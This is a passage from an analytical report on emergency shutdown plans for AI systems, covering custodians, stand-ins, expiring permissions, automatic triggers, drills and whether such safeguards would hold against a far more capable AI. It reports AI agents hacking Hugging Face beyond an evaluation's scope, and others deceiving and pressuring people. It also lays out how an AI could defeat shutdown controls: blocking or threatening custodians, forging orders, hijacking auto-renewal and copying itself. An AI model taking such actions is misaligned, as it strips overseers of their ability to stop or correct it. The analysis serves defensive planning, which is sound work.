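| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking their agents to the attack. |

The first stop came on 19 July, more than eight days after the attack began. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own research systems.

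Late detection explains only part of the delay, because staff had seen a warning two weeks before the attack and let the run continue. The evaluation tested hacking skills, so signs of hacking may have looked normal. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

Stopping the evaluation also did not stop every version of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using that family of models was off, but it later identified another version and shut it down on 29 July. A custodian who orders a shutdown therefore needs a reliable list of what is running.

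This account of the response is OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident that took place from 7 to 13 July.

### Stand-ins

An emergency plan can list, in order, who takes over when a custodian can't act, but it also has to specify when authority passes and how the next person finds out. For example, authority might pass if the duty manager hasn't answered on either of two channels within ten minutes. If the alert goes to everyone on the list at once, the deputy will already be awake and reading the evidence when the ten minutes run out. The engineer making the calls then tells the deputy, on a listed number, that authority has passed, and both write down the time.

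Suppose the list has four people, each with a 20% chance of not answering. If their absences are independent, the chance that nobody answers is 0.2⁴, or one in 625, and waiting ten minutes for each person who doesn't answer adds about 2.5 minutes on average. But a telephone outage would make all four unreachable at once.

Authority should pass to the next custodian when the current one does not respond, signals duress or asks to hand it over. A refusal to order a shutdown should count as a decision and not pass authority on. Otherwise, an engineer could work down the list until somebody said yes. Any one custodian on a list of five could then order a shutdown, which would make false orders much easier to obtain. After a refusal, any other custodian could still isolate the system briefly.

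Having a stand-in creates a new weakness, because people may dispute who is in charge. An AI could block the duty manager's telephone until authority passed to the deputy, then let the manager's calls through again. Both might believe they were in charge, and one might order a shutdown while the other called it off. The Department of Homeland Security, which would issue orders under the federal bill, has already had a dispute over who could lawfully lead it. In November 2020 Judge Nicholas Garaufis ruled that Chad Wolf had not been lawfully serving as acting secretary, and that his restrictions on an immigration programme were therefore invalid. An AI company's lawyers could raise the same objection to a shutdown order. A company's own plan can reduce the confusion by leaving authority with the stand-in until both people record a handover, and by keeping the system off while they disagree.

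An AI might also prefer to have the fourth person on the list in charge rather than the first, and stop the three people above from responding. Stand-ins therefore need the same preparation as the custodians they replace. The company can also reorder the list at random every week and keep it on paper.

Governments have a similar problem between agencies. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, called for a clearer division of responsibilities among US departments. In their fictional loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom in government to contact.

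A public authority could act if a company's own custodians did nothing, as under California's proposal. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make companies withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web (2026). That power might not have helped with the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

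### Permission that expires

A plan can also have the system shut down automatically unless custodians renew its permission to run every, say, 12 hours. An AI that silenced every custodian would then cause its own shutdown. Many trains work in a similar way, braking automatically unless the driver keeps operating a pedal or handle.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without a valid "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips. Unlike a licence in the developer's own software, a licence in the chip could stop a copy of the model that had escaped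 to another company's data centre.

If custodians fall silent at a random moment, a 12-hour permission leaves the system running for another six hours on average. An AI that could choose the moment would pick one just after a renewal and get the full 12 hours. A two-hour permission would cut that to two hours, but it requires 4,380 renewals a year, and custodians would soon approve them out of habit, as everyday approvers do.

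How often the permission lapses by accident depends on how often custodians are available. Suppose any two of five custodians must renew it twice a day. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, the permission would lapse by accident about once in 46 years, compared with about five times a year if each is unavailable 20% of the time.

Expiring permission also shifts the pressure onto whoever renews it, because the AI needs their approval to keep running. It could threaten them or send them false reports that everything is normal. Requiring two people to renew makes this harder, and a threatened custodian could give a duress signal while appearing to cooperate. An AI that wanted a rival switched off would only need to stop the rival's custodians from renewing in time.

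Managers tired of lapses may have a program renew the permission automatically. The safeguard would then be useless, and an AI that gained control of the program could renew its own permission. Expiring permission is easiest to maintain for systems that nobody depends on, such as test runs. A company could have permission for every evaluation expire at the end of the working day and require staff to give a reason for continuing overnight.

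### Automatic shutdown

An automatic shutdown needs no custodian at the moment of danger. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it aimed to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In a letter on 2 September 2026, it told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were still building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web adds that OpenAI did not provide the logs from the July incident. The letter also said that OpenAI would monitor its systems' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*.

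Under the arrangements described in OpenAI's technical report, people still decide whether to pause an activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond.

Thirty minutes is a large improvement on the five and a half hours of 19 July, and the rule means that the run is paused when staff are in doubt. But the rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. That alert was real, and staff let the run continue because they had found an explanation for it. It would be safer to require a pause unless staff can show that someone had authorised the activity.

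OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that assessment after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

An automatic shutdown can't respond to something the monitoring misses. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks designed to test its own monitoring, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

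False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose one run in a million is dangerous, and the monitoring catches half of the dangerous runs but wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. It would then cause about 200 false shutdowns for every justified one. These figures are invented, but companies run enough evaluations for even a tiny error rate to matter. That many false shutdowns might be tolerable for test runs, which staff can restart the next morning.

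Automatic shutdown also creates new custodians: the engineers who can change the trigger. One of them could block every later shutdown by raising the threshold, exempting a system or switching the trigger off for maintenance. An AI would have months to persuade, deceive or threaten that engineer, with no emergency to make colleagues more alert.

The company can protect the trigger by requiring two people to approve any change that loosens it and waiting a day before applying the change. Changes that tighten it can take effect immediately. Someone outside the engineering team should regularly compare the settings with a printed copy and set off the trigger on a test system to check that it works. If the company uses AI to write or review its software, people should make changes to the trigger without it.

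### What phishing training achieves

Stand-ins and the people who renew permissions still have to deal with forged messages. Organisations usually prepare staff for this with phishing training, which teaches people to recognise deceptive emails.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. In 2023 the organisation sent 19,789 employees, randomly assigned to five groups, one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In one group, anyone who clicked on the link saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or about that email.

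The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. The content of the email mattered far more, with click rates ranging from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. How recently people had taken the annual security course had no significant effect.

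Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one but didn't finish, though people who finish training may be more careful anyway.

Other large studies give little support to this kind of training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a click did not make them more resilient to phishing. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tried to reproduce such findings with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Neither lecture videos nor videos with interactive exercises significantly changed how often people clicked or reported the email. The click rate was 7.0%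 for easy forgeries and 15.0% for hard ones. The study's untrained group was small, and each employee received only one email.

Reporting worked better. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly exposed new phishing campaigns. In 36% to 55% of the cases Rozema and Davis examined, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it. A custodian who spots a forged order can likewise protect the others by reporting it.

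These experiments measured clicks on ordinary email, and a company could give a few custodians far better training than a web page. But a small improvement in each person helps a group very little. If training cut each of five custodians' chance of falling for a message from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one would fall for it would drop only from 41% to 35%.

Custodians who practise a fixed procedure have an easier task than those who must judge whether an order looks genuine. They call the listed number every time, which gets no harder as forgeries improve.

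None of these studies compared the two approaches directly. The closest evidence is in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 17 simulated campaigns at an American university. Staff who had clicked once were more likely to click again, mostly because some people are consistently more prone to it. But clicking also seemed to make another click somewhat more likely, and training pages that promoted reporting could largely remove that effect. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) recommends teaching staff to verify messages through known contact methods and report them quickly, but does not test such training. The case for a fixed procedure therefore rests mainly on reasoning, and it depends on people following the procedure under pressure.

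### A drill with results worth recording

Short of a real emergency, only a drill can show whether custodians follow the procedure. A useful drill runs from the first alert to the restart, on a test system with the same controls as the real one. The organisers might tell the first custodian not to answer, to see whether authority passes as planned. Engineers then suspend the test system, and the restart group decides whether to turn it back on.

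| Measure | How to take it | What a poor result may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a confirmed order | Time from the first alert to confirmation by a second channel, noting the slowest drill as well as the average | Old telephone numbers, or long waits before authority passes |
| Share of custodians reached | Call everyone on the list, including stand-ins, at an unexpected hour | Too few people, or too many on one network |
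| Share who skipped the second channel | Count everyone who acted or stood down without confirming | A slow procedure, or fear of punishment for delay |
| Response to an unannounced forged order | Count who obeyed it, who refused and who reported it, and how quickly | Custodians who check orders to stop but not orders to stand down |

Testing people with forged orders requires care, because Hawaii's false missile alert began as an unannounced drill. Organisers can announce a drill without revealing that one of its messages, such as an order to stand down, will be forged. Anyone who obeys the forged message then affects only the test system. Occasional forgeries outside announced drills are more realistic, but an observer should sit with the engineers and stop them before they touch a working service.

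If forged orders are too common, custodians may start refusing genuine ones. The company should include genuine orders in the drill and count how many custodians wrongly refuse them. Custodians also need to know that a mistake in a drill won't harm their careers, as UC San Diego Health assured its employees. Otherwise they may hide mistakes that the company needs to learn about.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that custodians reliably confirm orders. If ten custodians each confirm one order and nobody skips the check, the true rate of skipping could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes about 60 checks without a failure. Companies should therefore drill often and combine the results over several years.

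A real emergency might also begin during a drill, by chance or because an AI knew the date. Custodians therefore need a phrase that means the danger is real and that organisers never use in drills. The drill schedule and results should stay only on paper, because an AI that read them would learn when custodians are busy and which of them skip the check.

### RAND's recommendations and what has followed

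In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied on the developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking.

They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write clear procedures for escalating an alert, practise them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and should give developers' employees protected ways to raise concerns. Wasil and colleagues had already made some of these recommendations in 2024, when they called for plans with agreed triggers, staffed hotlines and regular drills.

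More definitions have appeared since then, but there is still no agreed one. A bipartisan bill of September 2025 defined a loss-of-control scenario, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The AI Kill Switch Act contains another definition. The institute also proposed a warning scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control with large-scale harm). The scale could help officials agree on how serious the evidence is, but the institute left concrete measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

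Reporting has advanced the most, with legal deadlines in California and New York. Escalation has improved largely in response to failure. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule, along with tools to halt evaluations across the company, only after the July attack. In its August report, OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause a system, isolate it or approve its return, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear during the incident.

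Exercises have received less attention. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two discussion exercises, which showed that participants did not fully understand what loss of control could involve. OpenAI's plan of action includes regular automated tests of its technical controls but lists no drills for the people who would have to respond to an alert.

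## Whether the safeguards hold against a far more capable AI

Drills can prepare custodians for the forgeries and arguments that people and existing AI systems produce, but no company can rehearse against an AI far more capable than any that exists. Predictions about whether the safeguards would hold against such an AI therefore rest mostly on reasoning rather than tests.

How well even a well-designed rule works depends on how often an AI can stop each custodian. If a far more capable AI could stop each one 90% of the time, it would have about a 92% chance of blocking a shutdown under a two-of-five rule, up from 0.7% in the earlier example.

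### The case that every safeguard fails

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. A far more capable AI would foresee the emergency plan. It could work out even the secret parts by considering what sensible defenders would do.
2. The defenders have to protect every route, whereas the AI needs only one weak point.
3. For each custodian, some argument, threat or forgery would work, and the AI could find it.
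4. The AI could use it without anyone discovering the attempt in time to respond.

If all four are true, the AI can block any shutdown. The argument needs the fourth because a custodian who reports an attempt gives everyone else a reason to switch the system off.

The best-known recent version appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book describes one way such an AI might win, but The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the details. They think the smartest party in a conflict has many options that no human has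 thought of.

That reasoning supports the first two premises better than the other two. An AI may think of a route that the defenders missed, but it doesn't follow that every person has a breaking point or that nobody will notice the attempt. A Lawfare review calls the book's central thesis unproven and says Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. The wording on the book's website is a little more cautious than the book's title. *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompanies a chapter called "We'd Lose", describes trying to counter or contain a superintelligent AI as "a dicey affair".

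### The AI-box role-plays

The third premise goes back to 2002, when Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a powerful AI would be safe in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He replied that the AI would persuade the programmers to release it, and he offered to test this in a private online chat. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the other person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. He agreed to pay the gatekeeper if the AI had not been released by the end of the chat.

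Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. The second game had a two-hour minimum, and Yudkowsky wrote at the time that McFadzean held out for about four hours. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people have also tried the experiment, and *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two more wins for the AI's side.

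The gatekeepers weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The two losses may mean that people with real money at stake are harder to persuade, but two games are too few to establish that. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Nobody outside the games can judge how the persuasion worked, because the players agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have been convinced, while people who don't know what happened find it harder to believe they are immune. His point about overconfidence is reasonable, but the secrecy also means that nobody can check whether the winning argument would work on a custodian in a real emergency, or whether it depended on both players knowing that no dangerous AI was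 involved.

After the second game, Yudkowsky published fuller rules for future games. Most of the restrictions they place on the gatekeeper remove a safeguard that an emergency plan could include.

| Rule for the gatekeeper | Safeguard it removes |
|---|---|
| One gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI | A two-person rule |
| The gatekeeper can't consult real friends or require the AI to face a committee | An adviser who hasn't heard the AI's case |
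| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time | A ban on contact with the suspect system |
| The person playing the AI supplies the results of any test | Evidence the AI can't alter |
| If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week | Time to investigate |

Yudkowsky chose these rules to answer a narrow claim, that a determined person could simply keep refusing, and they suit that purpose. He also suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but had no right to. He left others to try them.

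Two differences make the role-plays too reassuring. A human played the AI, and a superhuman AI would presumably do better. The gatekeeper also wins by doing nothing, so the role is closer to refusing a restart than to ordering a shutdown. The games provide no evidence about blackmail or forged orders, because the player could not make real threats and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase did not count.

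*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that the role-plays, a handful of unpublished conversations, may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that containment was a dead end and that they should work on giving AI the right goals instead.

In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a gaming forum, one contributor offers real prisoners as a counterexample. Many presumably argue for their release, yet guards don't usually let them out. The comparison is informal, and prisoners, unlike a far more capable AI, are no cleverer than their guards. But prisons also don't rely on each guard winning every argument. A guard convinced that a prisoner was innocent would still have no authority to release him, and would have to get past colleagues and locked gates.

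### Safeguards that do not depend on judgement

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's RAND work on limits that no intelligence can get around directly answers the third premise. A custodian who believes a forged order still can't make its invalid signature valid. An engineer whom the AI has completely won over can't restart a system if the restart also requires three other people.

The table sorts the main safeguards by what they rest on.

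| Safeguard | What it rests on | As AI improves | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a fake voice or message | Human hearing and attention | Weakens quickly | A good enough imitation |
| Resisting an argument | The custodian's judgement | Weakens | An argument suited to that person |
| Refusing a threat | Courage, and trust in the employer's protection | Weakens | A threat the employer can't protect against |
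| Digital signature | A mathematical problem nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a secret key | Weakens less | A stolen key, an altered register, a flaw in the device, or new mathematics |
| Physical presence | The AI having no body | Weakens less | A human accomplice, a robot, or an official whom the AI has already deceived |
| Separate custodians | The number of people the AI has to reach, and the lack of links between them | Weakens less | A common-cause failure, or an AI that can win over almost anyone |
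| Default of stopping | The system needing permission to continue | Weakens less | Control of the timer or switch, a copy elsewhere, or managers who turn the rule off |

The safeguards in the last four rows protect a decision after someone has made it, but they can't correct one that rests on a false briefing. Stopping by default does somewhat better, because it only requires that the AI fail to obtain a renewal, not that anyone reach the right conclusion.

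The security of signatures is also less certain than the table may suggest. Mathematicians have failed for decades to find a fast solution to the problems behind signatures, but they have not proved that none exists. A far more capable AI might find one, though the other attacks in the table would probably be easier.

### The risk of getting caught

Whenever a misaligned AI approaches a custodian, it gives that person something to report. Levy, Yang and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, point out that a bad argument may make an overseer more attentive and less trusting (*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, 2026). A failed attempt can also help people elsewhere. After the July incident in which an agent pressured a software maintainer, the UK's AI Security Institute built a test for that behaviour and, Levy and colleagues report, found a similar tendency to deceive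 in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The risk of exposure could make it much harder for an AI to block a shutdown. Suppose an AI approaches custodians one at a time, and each approach has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of exposure. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI tries again. The chance of winning over one custodian before exposure is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. Under a two-of-five rule, any two custodians can shut the AI down, so it has to win over four to block a shutdown. If the approaches are independent and one exposure ends the campaign, its chance of doing so is 0.20⁴, or one in 625.

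Suppose a more capable AI succeeds 30% of the time and is exposed 5% of the time. Its chance with one custodian rises to 0.30 / 0.35 = 86%, and its chance with four rises to about 54%. All these inputs are invented, but they show why the second premise is too simple. Under a rule like this, the AI has to find four weak points without anyone raising the alarm. The figures also show that the risk of exposure protects much less against an AI that seldom makes mistakes.

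Exposure helps only if a report leads to action. If a custodian tells a manager about a strange message and hears nothing for a week, the AI is not much worse off. An AI might also wait and approach all the custodians within the same few minutes, so that their reports arrive too late. Some AIs may accept a high risk of exposure because they expect their operators to switch them off anyway.

### What a delay is worth

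A defence that eventually fails can still be worth having if it delays the AI. Suppose a suspended AI will eventually persuade enough people to restart it, but the rules delay the restart by two days. In that time, a hospital can move to a backup system, engineers can replace credentials the AI may have copied, and other developers can look for the same problem in their own models. Investigators can also look for evidence that would change the custodians' minds.

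These benefits depend on the system being off, because a system that is still running can use the same two days to copy itself or hide evidence.

### An AI that goes around people

A capable AI might not need to deceive or threaten anyone. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay that grew out of a discussion at the British Foreign Office, lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- it gains power too quickly for people to react;
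- people don't notice its growing power or its harmful aims;
- it has spare parts or backups, so that no single failure stops it;
- people depend on it and resist losing it;
- it can defend itself, for example with weapons, hacking or propaganda;
- it copies itself or spreads.

Enough of any one of these could defeat a shutdown. Some arise without the AI planning them. For example, engineers build online services to survive a power failure, and a system with such backup may also survive someone cutting its power on purpose.

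The attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some support, because OpenAI's agents relied mainly on technical weaknesses. But they still depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, so staff could stop them. If an AI ran on machines its developer didn't know about, the owners of those machines would become custodians, probably without realizing it, and nobody would have trained them or put them on a contact list.

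*Un-unpluggability* is pessimistic about recovery at that stage and suggests that controls on computing power would probably come too late. Its main recommendation is to avoid building systems that people can't switch off. Decisions about network access and credentials are therefore as important to an emergency plan as the shutdown order. An AI with no route out of its data centre has to find a flaw in the barrier, or a person who will open it, to escape.

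### An AI that acts within minutes

Even custodians who make no mistakes may be too slow. In the earlier example, a confirmed order took between 12 and 57 minutes to arrive. If an AI doubled the number of its copies every ten minutes, there would be two copies when the fastest order arrived and 32 when the slowest did. Isolating the system before confirming the order would take three minutes, which is fast enough to prevent the first copy, but not if the AI could copy itself in one minute.

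Faster switches would help a little, but *Un-unpluggability* calls them a "minor palliative" because people still have to see the danger before using them. It adds that noticing a threat earlier can make up for a slow response. An AI that needs a minute to escape may have spent weeks looking for a way out, and monitoring might catch it during that search.

Only an automatic shutdown could respond in time to an attack that lasts minutes. Custodians would then matter mainly before an attack, when they set the trigger, and after it, when they decide whether to turn the system back on. They don't have to make either decision within minutes, so they have time to check the evidence.

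### When custodians still matter

Custodians can stop a dangerous system themselves if it still runs on machines they can reach, no working copy exists elsewhere, and something alerts them before the harm is done. These conditions are more likely to hold early on. The Spectator reports that even Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need humans to allow it to work at first and might have to manipulate them. During that period, it would depend on the people who control its access and power supply.

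If a small copy of the AI escapes but needs far more computing power to do serious damage, custodians at data centres can still refuse to supply it. That protection would disappear once the AI could steal access to enough computers, or pay for them under a false name without attracting attention.

If none of these conditions holds, training and two-person rules for custodians are of little use. Appointing more custodians can't fix the problem either, so a company that expects to build such a system would need a strong reason to think it was safe before running it.

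### What the evidence does not show

Critics can point out that much of this discussion concerns abilities nobody has convincingly demonstrated. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including deception, persuasion and the ability to replicate. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered the full scope of the property and would apply outside the laboratory.

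They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which means that it points towards a danger but has serious weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the evidence on persuasion was narrow. The evidence on autonomous replication, which an AI would need to escape its custodians by copying itself, was only "speculative", because the two studies pointed in opposite directions. The overall evidence was weak even though the selection of studies probably favoured striking results over null ones.

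Uuk and colleagues warn against treating this as reassurance. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the one that deceived strangers online in July 2026. Those incidents provide some of the real-world evidence the review found missing, though they don't show an AI resisting a determined shutdown. Researchers may never get some of the evidence, since no responsible researcher would release a dangerous AI to see whether it could spread.

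Tests may also miss dangerous abilities because models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Uuk and colleagues had earlier found that the evidence weighed weakly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because much of the older evidence came from quizzes that a model could pass by memorising answers. But they leave planners unsure how far to trust a good test result.

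Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about which cases of AI persuasion are riskiest. A company that prepares only for the approach its own experts fear most may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people discuss loss of control without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, systems far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and an AI can do so by disruption alone, without gaining control of anything itself. An emergency plan that would fail against a superhuman AI may still stop one of these weaker systems.
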